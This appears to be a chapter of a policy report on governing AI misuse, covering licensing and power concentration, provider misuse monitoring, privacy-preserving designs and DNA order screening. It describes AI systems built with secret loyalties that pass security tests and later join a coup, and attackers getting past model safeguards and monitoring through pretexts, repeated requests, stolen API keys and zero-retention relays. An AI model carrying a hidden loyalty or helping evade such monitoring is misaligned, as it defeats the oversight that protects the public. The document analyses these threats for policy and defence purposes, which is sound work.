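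### Measuring what a company contributes

Companies also affect a society's resilience, through what they release and the help they give when it goes wrong. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the country framework to companies that deploy AI agents, systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks, and defines 16 indicators. The indicators for vulnerability include how widely customers use the agents and how much an agent may do without human approval. Those for coping capacity include the means to halt an agent and repair the harm it did. Those for adaptive capacity include outside testing, public reports of incidents, and tools that let customers control the agents themselves.

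Simons and colleagues tried the method on Microsoft. They searched 21 public documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant excerpts. Microsoft's coverage was strongest where resilience fitted its product strategy, as with identity controls for agents, capability tests and defensive security products. It was weaker on commitments that might cost the company money or limit its freedom, such as fixed red lines, duties to shut a system down, and remedies for people harmed by an agent. Microsoft placed many critical-risk uses in a "sensitive" category, which required internal notification but did not ban them outright.

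Counting words is a poor substitute for reading the text. The search found 25 excerpts on risk thresholds, more than for any other indicator, yet red lines set in advance were among the weaker areas.

A study of public documents can't establish what a company does in practice. Microsoft may have unpublished safeguards, or may apply its published ones badly. Simons and colleagues have not yet tested whether two people would code the documents the same way, or whether better coverage goes with fewer incidents. Their indicators also deal more with agents that malfunction than with users who intend harm.

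Companies can use the word "resilience" to pass responsibility to customers and the public, who then have to adjust to whatever the companies release. An assessor should therefore ask who does the work of adapting and who pays for it. For example, a company that releases a risky agent with a long guide to safe use has moved much of that work to its customers.

Neither version of the framework assesses who gains control from a measure. Gandhi and colleagues list AI-enabled counterterrorism tools among their examples of adaptive capacity, and a government could use the same tools to track its opponents. They also suggest that developers could adjust safeguards to each country's preparedness. That might prevent attacks, but it would let a company use a score to decide that people in a poorly prepared country should have a more restricted model. Gandhi and colleagues see the danger and want affected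 communities to help choose which risks count.

### How a safety measure can centralise control

Safety measures concentrate power in several ways. A supplier that controls a chokepoint and may turn away suspected terrorists can also turn away a competitor. Information can become one-sided, as when a company can read every user's conversations but users can't find out how it treats them. Officials may get discretion that no court or legislature reviews, and a company or agency may get exclusive access to a capability. Compliance may cost so much that only the largest firms can afford it. Governments can also use enforcement tools, such as registers and tracking devices, for other purposes.

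Licensing could open several of these routes at once. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) in response to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly licences to develop them. He argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, just as no manufacturer can build a computer that nobody could use for blackmail. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a narrow service built on it, as ChatGPT was built on GPT-4.

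The company's staff would keep the full model. They could retrain it, study its internal workings, change its weights and use it to build a better one, so their lead would grow. They would also know more about it than anyone else, including the government trying to regulate them. Howard expected people who wanted power to respond by stealing the weights, spending about $100 million to train their own model, or seeking jobs in the companies and government departments that controlled access. New companies would need the licensing board's permission to compete, and the board might become the most powerful group in the world.

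The strongest part of this argument is the gap between full and limited access. That gap matters less while open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, because outsiders then have full access to models close to the frontier. Howard's worst case would require a rule that also stopped people publishing these open-weight models, and he thought the white paper's proposals would do that. He accepted that if AI turned out less powerful than its developers hoped, licensing would at worst be unnecessary and favour a few firms.

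He is less convincing when he says that models do harm only when somebody uses them, so developing one can't be harmful. Published weights can't be recalled, so the last chance to prevent a catastrophic use may come before release. He also relies on most people being well-intentioned and able to use AI to protect one another. That is a good argument about software flaws, but it takes only one person to release a contagious pathogen.

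Howard would regulate risky applications and make the people who misuse AI liable. He would require anyone connecting an AI system to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, with safety checks in some cases. If devices that print DNA turned out to be dangerous, he would secure them, which he considers a big job but a much smaller one than restricting the world's computers. These measures place the burden on those closer to the harm and give nobody control over who may build a model.

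### When restraint needs a dominant authority

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is less worried about domestic regulation. He writes about slowing AI development to prevent humans from losing control of AI systems, but governing misuse would require much the same institutions. He points out that a regulator can halt or allow development without building or running anything itself. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but doesn't make them, and America still has more than one aircraft manufacturer. AI companies could likewise submit evidence of safety to a neutral body, keep their secrets from one another, and continue to compete.

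Howard's all-powerful board and Carlsmith's aviation-style regulator could be the same institution on paper. Which one it became would depend on whether developers could appeal, whether newcomers could afford to qualify, and whether the regulator's own government wanted the technology. The aviation comparison is weakest on the last point, because a government may gain a lot by keeping a powerful model from the public and using it alone, but gains little by keeping an aircraft from passengers.

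Carlsmith thinks the danger grows when restraint has to cover rival countries. No neutral third party exists to inspect an American project and a Chinese one. If the inspectors include people loyal to a rival, each side will expect its secrets to leak. Countries could instead share everything, but the country in the lead would be reluctant to do so. They could also merge their projects or accept rules enforced by one power with overwhelming military strength, but either option would put control in very few hands.

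The length of the restraint matters too. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need 3.3 halvings to catch up with a leader who had paused, or a little over two years. A project with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. (The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 5 to 14 months per halving, and a pause would probably slow research.)

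A short restriction can therefore focus on large datacentres, which are hard to hide. A long one would also require policing research, and Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research "extremely scary". He thinks a pause of a few years is feasible but doubts that one lasting decades would be. To limit abuse, he suggests spreading oversight across independent bodies, requiring transparency, and using sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless it is renewed.

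He also warns against assuming that power would stay where it is without restraint. AI companies and governments may accumulate power even without new safety rules, and a delay might give society time to strengthen its checks on them. But a delay that bound only democracies could give authoritarian states the lead. A fair test of a measure compares its effect on power, at home and abroad, with what would probably happen if nobody adopted it.

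### Exclusive access and coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines the most serious version of exclusive access. Like Amodei, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar start from the point that anyone seizing power is limited by the need for human helpers. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of the soldiers, officials and technical experts whom a coup now needs, so their consent would no longer be necessary.

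They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or military commander could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. The leader of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that a military robot could pass its security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few people in a company or government could have sole use of systems that surpass human experts at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy, and use that advantage to build up their power until they could take over.

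The third route begins with exclusive access, which safety measures often create. A government might decide that a model's hacking ability is too dangerous for the public and confine it to one agency. Even if the government is right that criminals would misuse it, the agency's director could end up with a tireless expert workforce that nobody else can match. A human team of the same size would include people with different backgrounds and loyalties. Simons and colleagues argue that in ordinary organisations such differences slow a group down and help it notice its mistakes.

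Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to forbid their systems from helping with a coup, check them for secret loyalties, and share frontier capabilities with several institutions. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

The analysis rests on scenarios and assumes AI that is more broadly capable than humans. It can't give a reliable probability. A would-be dictator might still need robots, fuel, money and public acceptance that software couldn't supply. But the precautions don't depend on knowing the probability. If an agency needs a restricted model, a second body can hold the logs, and a rule can prevent anyone from directing the model alone. Both would also help against ordinary corruption.

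### Five questions about power

The routes to centralised control lead to questions that someone can put to any proposal:

- Who decides? It is safer if one body sets the standard, another applies it, and neither has sole use of the capability it withholds from others.
- Who can refuse or appeal? A person or company needs to know the reason for a decision and to have somewhere independent to challenge it, quickly enough for the challenge to matter.
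- Who can see? Courts, legislators and outside researchers need enough information to detect abuse, even where publishing the details would help attackers.
- What expires? Powers, stored data and individual orders can each have an end date. This matters most for emergency powers.
- Who is exempt? An agency that escapes its own rule may gain exclusive access. But an exemption for small developers can disperse power, by sparing them costs that only incumbents can bear.

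In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan identify three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention: it is precautionary, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government, for instance through an emergency declaration or executive order. A measure needn't have all three to count, but each one raises the standard of justification it has to meet. A precautionary measure is even harder to justify if a less restrictive one could deal with the same risk.

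An American law on bomb-making instructions shows how a legislature can reduce these marks. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any such instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who had knowingly aided a crime, so prosecutors could still pursue an accomplice, but chemistry teachers and curious people no longer had to worry about being prosecuted.

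The three marks are less helpful with private power, because a company can keep its best model for its own staff without declaring an emergency or bypassing a legislature. They also don't apply when a parliament creates a dangerous licensing board through normal procedures. Asking the five questions reveals both problems, so it makes sense to use them with the marks.

The delay on publishing weights shows how a measure's design can matter. Suppose a country wants to delay publication of the weights of any model that scores above a set level on a biology test, and is choosing between two rules.

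| Question | Three-month wait set by law | Approval by a ministry for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The legislature, once, for all developers | Officials, each time |
| Who can refuse or appeal? | A developer can challenge the test result in court | A developer can appeal only if the law provides for it |
| Who can see? | Anyone can read the rule and check the date | Officials may keep their reasons secret |
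| What expires? | Each delay, after three months | Nothing, unless the law sets a deadline |
| Who is exempt? | Foreign developers, in practice | Foreign developers, and perhaps firms the ministry favours |

Both rules are precautionary and burden developers who have done nothing wrong. Neither reaches foreign developers, which is the main weakness of both on resilience. The fixed wait concentrates power much less, but it would let an unusually dangerous model come out on schedule, whereas the ministry could hold it back. A legislature could get most of the benefit of holding such models back by letting officials ask a court to extend the wait, with published reasons and a new end date. The court would then share a power that the ministry would otherwise hold alone.

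### When dispersing power adds to the danger

A serious objection from people who fear catastrophic misuse is that power can be dangerous because many people have it. Suppose 1,000 organisations can each run a model capable of guiding a biological attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If only five organisations have the model and each is ten times as likely to misuse it, the chance is about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a large number of mostly responsible owners can be more dangerous than a few less responsible ones.

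Vetoes can make misuse less likely. If three people must all consent before anyone uses the model, and each would independently give wrongful consent one time in ten, all three would do so one time in a thousand. But if one minister appoints all three and they always agree with him, the figure could be one in ten again. Vetoes also block some proper requests. If each person independently refuses a tenth of them, only 73% get through.

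For a capability that could cause a catastrophe in one use, it makes sense to limit the number of holders and divide the authority over them. For most other capabilities, wide access is safer, because people can recover from individual misuse and use the same tools to defend themselves. The objection therefore justifies restricting some models, but not letting whoever holds them act alone.

Another objection is that open-weight models disperse less power than their supporters claim. Anyone may download the weights, but a company with a large datacentre can run thousands of copies or spend far more computing power on each answer. Training a competitive model from scratch is harder still. Howard hoped that volunteers might pool their gaming graphics cards, though he admitted that organising them would be difficult. For now, the public depends on a handful of companies that could stop publishing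 their weights.

The objection is right about equality, but it leaves out that nobody can take published weights away from a hospital that uses them. Researchers can also examine the weights without asking permission. These advantages need only modest computing power, though a hospital that rents its computers depends on another supplier. Anyone who claims that a release disperses power should say who could run the model at a useful scale and from whom they would have to rent the machines.

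The economist Glen Weyl asks whom "defensive" technology defends. A network of cameras may protect residents from a bomber, but it may also protect a mayor from protesters. Repairing software flaws is about as defensive as a measure can be, but it protects whoever owns the software. Repairs keep police spyware off a journalist's phone, but repairs to a secret police force's own software also keep journalists from learning whom it is watching.

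The label "defensive" is still useful despite Weyl's question, because technologies differ in how much their protection depends on the operator. Filtered air protects everyone in the room, including people the building's owner dislikes, while a camera network protects the people its operator chooses. A useful test of a technology proposed as defensive is whether it would still protect someone who had fallen out with the people running it.

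## Monitoring for misuse without general surveillance

Monitoring for misuse, unlike filtering air, requires observing people. An AI company that does it has to process what its customers write, and nearly all of them are doing nothing wrong. How much power this gives the company, or a government behind it, depends on what the system monitors, who runs it, how long the records last, who may search them, and what happens to a person it flags.

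### What the system observes

A single exchange is the simplest thing to check. Companies screen users' requests and the main model's answers with classifiers, which are models trained to recognise a particular kind of content. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a classifier that blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study mutations that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity.

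Some misuse can't be seen in any single exchange. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like those of a normal role-playing app, and nothing in any one conversation revealed that the customer was paying to talk to a machine. A Russian procurement manager asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches. Each request was ordinary, but together they formed a scheme to get European goods around trade controls.

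To catch cases like these, a company has to compare many conversations and often many accounts, looking for a shared proxy server, payment card or style of prompt. Finding careful attackers this way also builds detailed profiles of users. A company can limit the intrusion by linking records only after something specific has raised suspicion, but it will then miss attackers who never do anything suspicious enough to prompt that step.

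Someone also has to decide what the classifiers should ignore. Anthropic's biology classifier mostly let through two projects on venoms and toxins by design. It is meant to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, and research on new toxins can also lead to painkillers. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such technical work, and that a company offering advanced biological capabilities has to know who is using them.

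### Who observes, and whether they know the customer

The company that runs the model sees the prompts and the answers, but a cloud company that rents out computers may see only how heavily a customer uses them. Goemans and colleagues describe how a cloud company could check its customers' identities, automatically scan some of their content, and look for unusual patterns of computing. A search for software flaws might cause a spike in use, for example, although such spikes may become too common to stand out.

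They think these methods work best together. A classifier's warning and a spike in computing use could justify inspecting particular logs, unless the activity fitted the known purposes of a verified customer. But they acknowledge serious legal, technical and commercial obstacles. Critics say know-your-customer checks for cloud companies are incompatible with privacy rules, and content is hard to scan when a customer rents bare hardware to run its own model.

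In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist cyberattacks. Few customers are large enough to train such models. Running one takes far less hardware, so a rule meant to catch attackers who only use a model would cover a huge number of small businesses.

Checking a customer's identity also doesn't establish who uses the account later. Software connects to a model with an API key, which works like a password, and its use is billed to the account's owner. One hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys, and rotated among them so the traffic blended in with the owners'. An identity check would have led investigators to the victims of the theft. A criminal group sent people to fake verification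 pages that relayed the real check, then kept the sessions its victims had verified with their own identities.

Resellers create a further gap. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. A know-your-customer rule that checked only the reseller would have missed that customer. Requiring resellers to check their own customers would help, but only with resellers who comply.

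Anthropic can require identity verification when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This is much narrower than the universal register of AI users considered earlier. Innocent people can still lose their anonymity or accounts because of a false alarm, so the company needs to explain what triggered the check and offer a way to contest it.

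Even a company with a narrow monitoring policy can see a lot of sensitive data. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. One customer had uploaded surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another had revealed live credentials from several large Chinese companies. These customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, but their data went to an American company. Anthropic observes that AI providers gain a view of threats that even governments lack. This is a good reason to have them look for attackers and to restrict what else they may look for.

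### How long records last and who may search them

Deleting records quickly protects users from thieves, curious employees and future governments, but it also makes slow or scattered misuse harder to find. Some business customers pay for "zero data retention", under which the provider doesn't store their conversations. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this. But the chikungunya request came through a platform that used a zero-retention service to hide its users' content. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026. The operator returned within days, and the researchers kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners.

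Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary to offer its most advanced biological capabilities safely. A company could require retention only for those capabilities and leave other customers with zero retention. For everyone else, a classifier could check each exchange as it happens and save only what it flags. Goemans and colleagues similarly suggest that cloud companies keep and inspect specific logs only when a highly precise detector indicates a particular kind of misuse.

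A company can keep a promise to delete records only as long as the law allows. In May 2025, a court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, though the case had nothing to do with misuse. Any stored conversation can become evidence in a legal dispute, so the surest protection is not to store it.

Outsiders can partly check what data governments request from AI companies. Anthropic has published half-yearly reports on these requests, and a sudden rise in their number would be a useful warning. Outsiders could not tell from that number whether the company's own staff had looked up a journalist or a former partner. To detect that, the company needs to log every staff search of user data, require a reason for each one, and have people outside the investigating team review the logs.

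### What a flag leads to

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators review suspicious activity, try to work out who is behind it, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and sometimes share their findings with governments. The review matters most for innocent users, because attackers are so rare.

Suppose a hypothetical AI service has 1 billion users, of whom 1,000 are attackers. Its detector catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 attackers and about 1 million innocent people, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct, even though the detector looks excellent by the usual measures. With a false positive rate ten times lower, it would still flag about 100,000 innocent people.

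Suppose the company then checks the people it flagged for a second, independent sign of misuse, which 80% of the attackers and 2% of the innocent people show. Human reviewers examine everyone who shows this second sign. They confirm 90% of the attackers and wrongly confirm 1% of the innocent people.

| Stage | Attackers remaining | Innocent people remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
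| After the detector | 990 | About 1,000,000 |
| After the second sign | 792 | About 20,000 |
| After human review | 713 | About 200 |

Without the second sign, reviewers who spent 15 minutes on each flag would need about 250,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 140 people. With it, about 12 people could spend an hour on each case and finish in a year. But the second sign also raises the number of missed attackers from 10 to 287. These figures depend on the second sign being independent of the first. If both are triggered by the word "virus", the second will remove very few virologists from the flagged cases.

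The later stages therefore determine whether the system is useful, and most of its power lies there too. If the company banned everyone the detector flagged, it would cut off a million innocent people to stop 990 attackers. If it sent all the flags to the police, the government would have a list of a million innocent people marked as possible criminals, which it could keep and search for other purposes. If it sent only the confirmed cases, about one in five of those people would still be innocent, so the police would have to treat each name as a lead and find separate evidence.

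Responses to suspected misuse should be more severe only when the evidence is stronger. A single flag might justify refusing one answer, which does little harm if the user is innocent. A person should decide whether to ban a user, and the user should be able to appeal. Reporting someone to the police should require evidence of a serious and fairly specific threat. A team separate from the investigators should make that decision, because people who have spent weeks on a case may find it hard to drop.

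Real reviewers face a similar problem even when they start with a much more suspicious group. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

### What the misuse reports show

AI companies' own reports leave little doubt that monitoring catches real attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion operation, a North Korean employment fraud, and ransomware sold by a criminal with only basic coding skills. A year later, Anthropic reported that extortionists had used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaching a software supplier and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

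Google's threat researchers reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers were using its Gemini model mainly for research, coding help and writing, and had gained no new capabilities from it. By November 2025, they had described malware that queried a language model while running, and an attacker who got help from Gemini by claiming to be in a hacking competition.

OpenAI's investigators have sometimes benefited from users' carelessness. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of romance scammers in Cambodia in which users asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". In October 2026, OpenAI banned Russian operatives who had been using ChatGPT largely to write reports for their superiors. The disinformation researcher Darren Linvill, quoted in KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*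 (2026), thought this shortcut had helped get them caught.

Provider monitoring can also expose misuse by governments. Anthropic found Chinese police and state security offices using Claude to profile dissidents, and a consultant for the Malian security authorities using it to design a system for intercepting calls on all the country's mobile networks. People who fear centralised control also have an interest in catching such users. But the safeguards worked inconsistently. In one of the Chinese cases, Claude refused a request but complied when the user asked again. In another, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

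None of these reports can show how much misuse the companies missed. Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, selecting only those with enough detail to study. Its later case studies aren't typical either, because it chose them as notable. A rise in the number of cases a company reports may be due to more attackers or more investigators.

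The harm is just as hard to measure. OpenAI estimated the scams' effects mainly from what the scammers typed, which it could not verify. The Russian operatives even asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI didn't disclose how many accounts it had banned. In the Iranian operation it exposed at the same time, fake journalists had placed nearly 100 articles in real outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, so a ban can come long after the harm begins.

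Companies and outsiders can estimate how much misuse goes undetected. Outside testers could open accounts, attempt specified kinds of misuse and record how many attempts the company caught. Police who seize a criminal's computer could check which AI accounts the criminal had used and whether the provider had noticed the misuse. A company could also compare two independent detection methods. If one finds 100 attackers, the other finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 200 (100 × 80 ÷ 40). Together the methods have found 140, which suggests that 60 remain undetected. The estimate would be too low if the cleverest attackers could evade both methods.

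### Sharing threats without sharing a blacklist

Attackers use products from more than one company, so one company's refusal may achieve little. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a growing number of actors who used several models, and the Chinese dating studio used one company's model for conversation and others for pictures and suggested replies. An OpenAI model declined to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the person's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

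AI companies can tell one another about the misuse they find. The safest things to share are facts about methods, such as malicious web addresses or a prompt that defeats a safeguard, since another company can use them without knowing anybody's name. Sharing lists of banned people is riskier, because if every company acted on the first one's decision, a single mistake could shut an innocent person out of all capable models. A company that receives a name should therefore look for evidence on its own service before acting.

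Sharing information about misuse is even harder between rival governments. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposes that the United States and China exchange information about people who misuse AI, including sample prompts, patterns of behaviour and the individuals or groups who may be responsible. Both countries would benefit from learning about a plot to make a pathogen. But a channel that passed on names could also help a government find its critics. China calls some Uyghur armed groups terrorists, and Anthropic caught a China-aligned operation using Claude to recruit informants near such groups in Syria while also surveilling Uyghur journalists. It would be safer to begin by sharing information about methods of misuse and about the few threats that both governments define in the same way.

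Governments can also require incident reports. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers only a short list of severe events, so it excludes most of the fraud and hacking that companies describe in their own reports. A broader law could require companies to report totals for each kind of misuse, the number of accounts wrongly banned, and the time between first misuse and detection. Officials could then compare companies without receiving anyone's conversations.

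### Designs that reveal less

Some technical designs let a company or a government learn about misuse while seeing less of what people write. Anthropic introduced one of them, Clio, in 2024 to study how people use Claude. It works in stages:

1. A model reads each conversation and extracts features such as the topic and language, under instructions to leave out personal details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar features into clusters and discards any cluster with too few users or conversations.
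3. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details, and another check looks for any that slipped through.
4. Analysts browse the clusters instead of the conversations.

In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, whose conversations had looked harmless individually. The minimum cluster size protects individuals, but it also hides a lone attacker with an unusual plan. Clio is therefore better at discovering new kinds of misuse than at finding a particular dangerous person. Users still have to trust Anthropic to keep the minimum high and to trace clusters back to accounts only for good reasons. They also have to trust the models that read their conversations to omit private details.

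Structured transparency, which Bostrom suggested for surveillance systems, is a more general approach. Andrew Trask and co-authors set it out in a 2020 paper, *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. The aim is to let someone learn the answer to one question without also getting the data behind it. Suppose the police have a court order covering 50 suspects and want to know whether an AI company has confirmed any of them as attackers. The paper's five components would apply as follows:

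- Input privacy: cryptography compares the two lists without showing the police the company's list or the company the names of the suspects.
- Output privacy: the police learn only which suspects match, and nothing about other users.
- Input verification: digital signatures establish that the police list is the one the court approved and that the company hasn't altered its own.
- Output verification: each side can check that the agreed comparison, and no other, produced the answer.
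- Flow governance: nobody can change the question or run it again unless several independent parties consent.

This would prevent a quiet search through a million flagged accounts, but not a bad court order. The public would still have to trust that the consenting parties were independent, and the hardware or code might have flaws. Simple comparisons of lists are practical today, but Goemans and colleagues think monitoring the content of highly confidential cloud workloads might require further technical advances.

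Zero-knowledge proofs, mentioned earlier as a way to show that a user is human, can also show that she is eligible for restricted tools. A university might check that someone is a qualified virologist and put a signed credential on her phone. When she requests access to a restricted biology model, the phone produces a proof that she holds a valid credential that the university hasn't cancelled. The AI company can verify the proof without learning her name. The phone can also generate a code that is always the same for that company but different for every other, so the company can ban her without being able to track her elsewhere.

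The company then has to trust the university's checks, and the virologist has to trust the university not to withdraw her credential because of her politics. She could also lend her phone to someone else. The proof hides her identity but not what she types, so she could still reveal who she is by pasting in a draft paper with her name on it.

### Evidence from telephone records and banking

Governments have tried large-scale monitoring before, and the results suggest that collecting more data does not necessarily catch more attackers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Analysts who had grounds to suspect a number could examine its contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one further step of contacts.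 If each person had 100 contacts, one suspect would lead to up to a million people.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency with access to classified material, reviewed the programme in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect. He wasn't planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. The board recommended ending the programme, with two of its five members dissenting.

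The failure was mainly due to duplication, since investigators could usually get the records they needed by asking for a particular suspect's calls. Provider monitoring is different because the misuse happens on the provider's own service, where often nobody else can see it. The lesson is to ask what each additional store of data reveals that a targeted request wouldn't. Live classifiers would probably reveal misuse that such requests would miss, but a government archive of everyone's conversations would probably add little, because the companies could answer a court order about a particular suspect.

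Rules against money laundering are a closer parallel because they make private companies check their customers and report suspicious behaviour. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of criminal money flowing through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Europol found in 2017 that European authorities further investigated only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports. In a 2020 article, the researcher Ronald Pol estimated that complying with the rules cost more than 100 times what authorities recovered from criminals.

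These estimates are rough, and seizures don't capture every effect of the rules, which may deter some crimes and make others more expensive. Bank records also help convict people whom the police already suspect. But the rules shut out customers who have done nothing wrong. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American group that represents charities, found that two-thirds of US nonprofits working abroad had banking problems such as delayed transfers and closed accounts.

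Banks sometimes turn away legitimate charities because regulators can fine them heavily for missing a criminal, while wrongly refusing a charity costs them little. A law that fined AI companies only for the attackers they missed would create the same incentive, and companies would probably ban students who asked about pathogens and anyone else whose work looked strange. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring companies to explain bans and decide appeals quickly, and by measuring wrongful bans as carefully as missed attacks.

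### Models that no provider can see

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the prompts and answers never leave it, so the developer has nothing to monitor. The developer could include monitoring software, but the user could delete it. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) argues that capable local models have therefore made it impossible to detect misuse for weapons of mass destruction.

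That is true of models on private hardware, but many attackers still choose hosted ones. The Chinese influence operation that OpenAI described used locally deployed models, yet one of its participants also used ChatGPT to edit reports about it. Other people used stolen keys and relays to reach Claude even though open-weight models were freely available. Hosted models are often more capable, and the largest open-weight models need expensive machines that many users would have to rent. Provider monitoring is therefore most valuable while a dangerous capability exists only in closed models. For hacking, that period has recently lasted about four to seven months.

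Extending the same monitoring to local models would mean putting inspection software on private computers, which would be general surveillance. Hardware checks that report a chip's location would not show what its owner was asking a model. It is better to look for attacks where they reach the outside world, for example when someone orders synthetic DNA or breaks into a network. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) proposes training AI systems on the normal behaviour of banks, power grids and laboratories so that they can flag anything unusual. Banks already detect fraudulent payments this way, and the method works whichever model the attacker used.

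Such systems still raise false alarms, but many of these do less harm. When a substation shows a strange voltage reading, an engineer checks a transformer and nobody becomes a suspect. Nouri would also use these systems against disinformation, which would again put people under suspicion, because a detector that learns what normal political speech looks like will flag those who depart from it.

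## Controlling the materials and services an attack needs

An AI model can't supply DNA or laboratory equipment, so a person planning a biological attack has to get them elsewhere, and the seller can check the order and the buyer's identity. This check works whichever model gave the advice, including a stolen one or one running on a private computer, where no AI company can see the requests. It also works against attackers who used no AI. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan therefore recommend better screening of DNA orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts look for gaps in both.

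Physical controls also require less foresight than controls on models. Goemans and colleagues point out that users may combine a model with things its developer never had, such as data on unpublished pathogens, so pre-release tests can miss what the combination can do. A company that sells DNA only has to recognise a dangerous order, without predicting these combinations.

Screening orders for custom DNA burdens few people, because the buyers are mostly laboratories. A rule for sellers gives nobody control over what the public may ask or read, though it gives somebody a say over biological research. In June 2026, an open letter called for mandatory screening. Its signatories included life scientists, security experts and former White House officials, according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google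 DeepMind also signed, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which notes that the cost would fall mainly on DNA suppliers rather than AI developers. AI companies therefore have a commercial reason to favor screening, and their support for it does not justify relaxing the safeguards on their own models.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The value of physical controls depends partly on whether AI can already get a novice through the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest public randomised trial on the question. The few earlier hands-on studies were brief or had at most ten participants. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with or without mid-2025 AI models. The tasks required skills that could serve either research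 or misuse. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results.

About four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five of those without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the true difference could be anywhere from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, by a rough calculation. A rise of a few points would matter if many people tried.

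One possible explanation is that laboratory skill is hard to convey in writing. Another is that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND found when they later analysed the participants' conversations, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes might therefore help a novice more, even if hands-on skill is still difficult to teach. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The result is reassuring about mid-2025, but it would be unwise to rely on novices remaining incompetent.

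### How a company screens an order

In 2006, a reporter from The Guardian ordered a segment of smallpox DNA for delivery to a London flat. A single segment is generally harmless, but the order showed that suppliers weren't looking closely at what they sold. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) says the debate that followed prompted five large suppliers to form the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agree on a common screening procedure.

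*How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the American think tank IFP, argues that DNA orders make a good chokepoint because they show what someone wants and who they are. It also counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work on the problem full-time.

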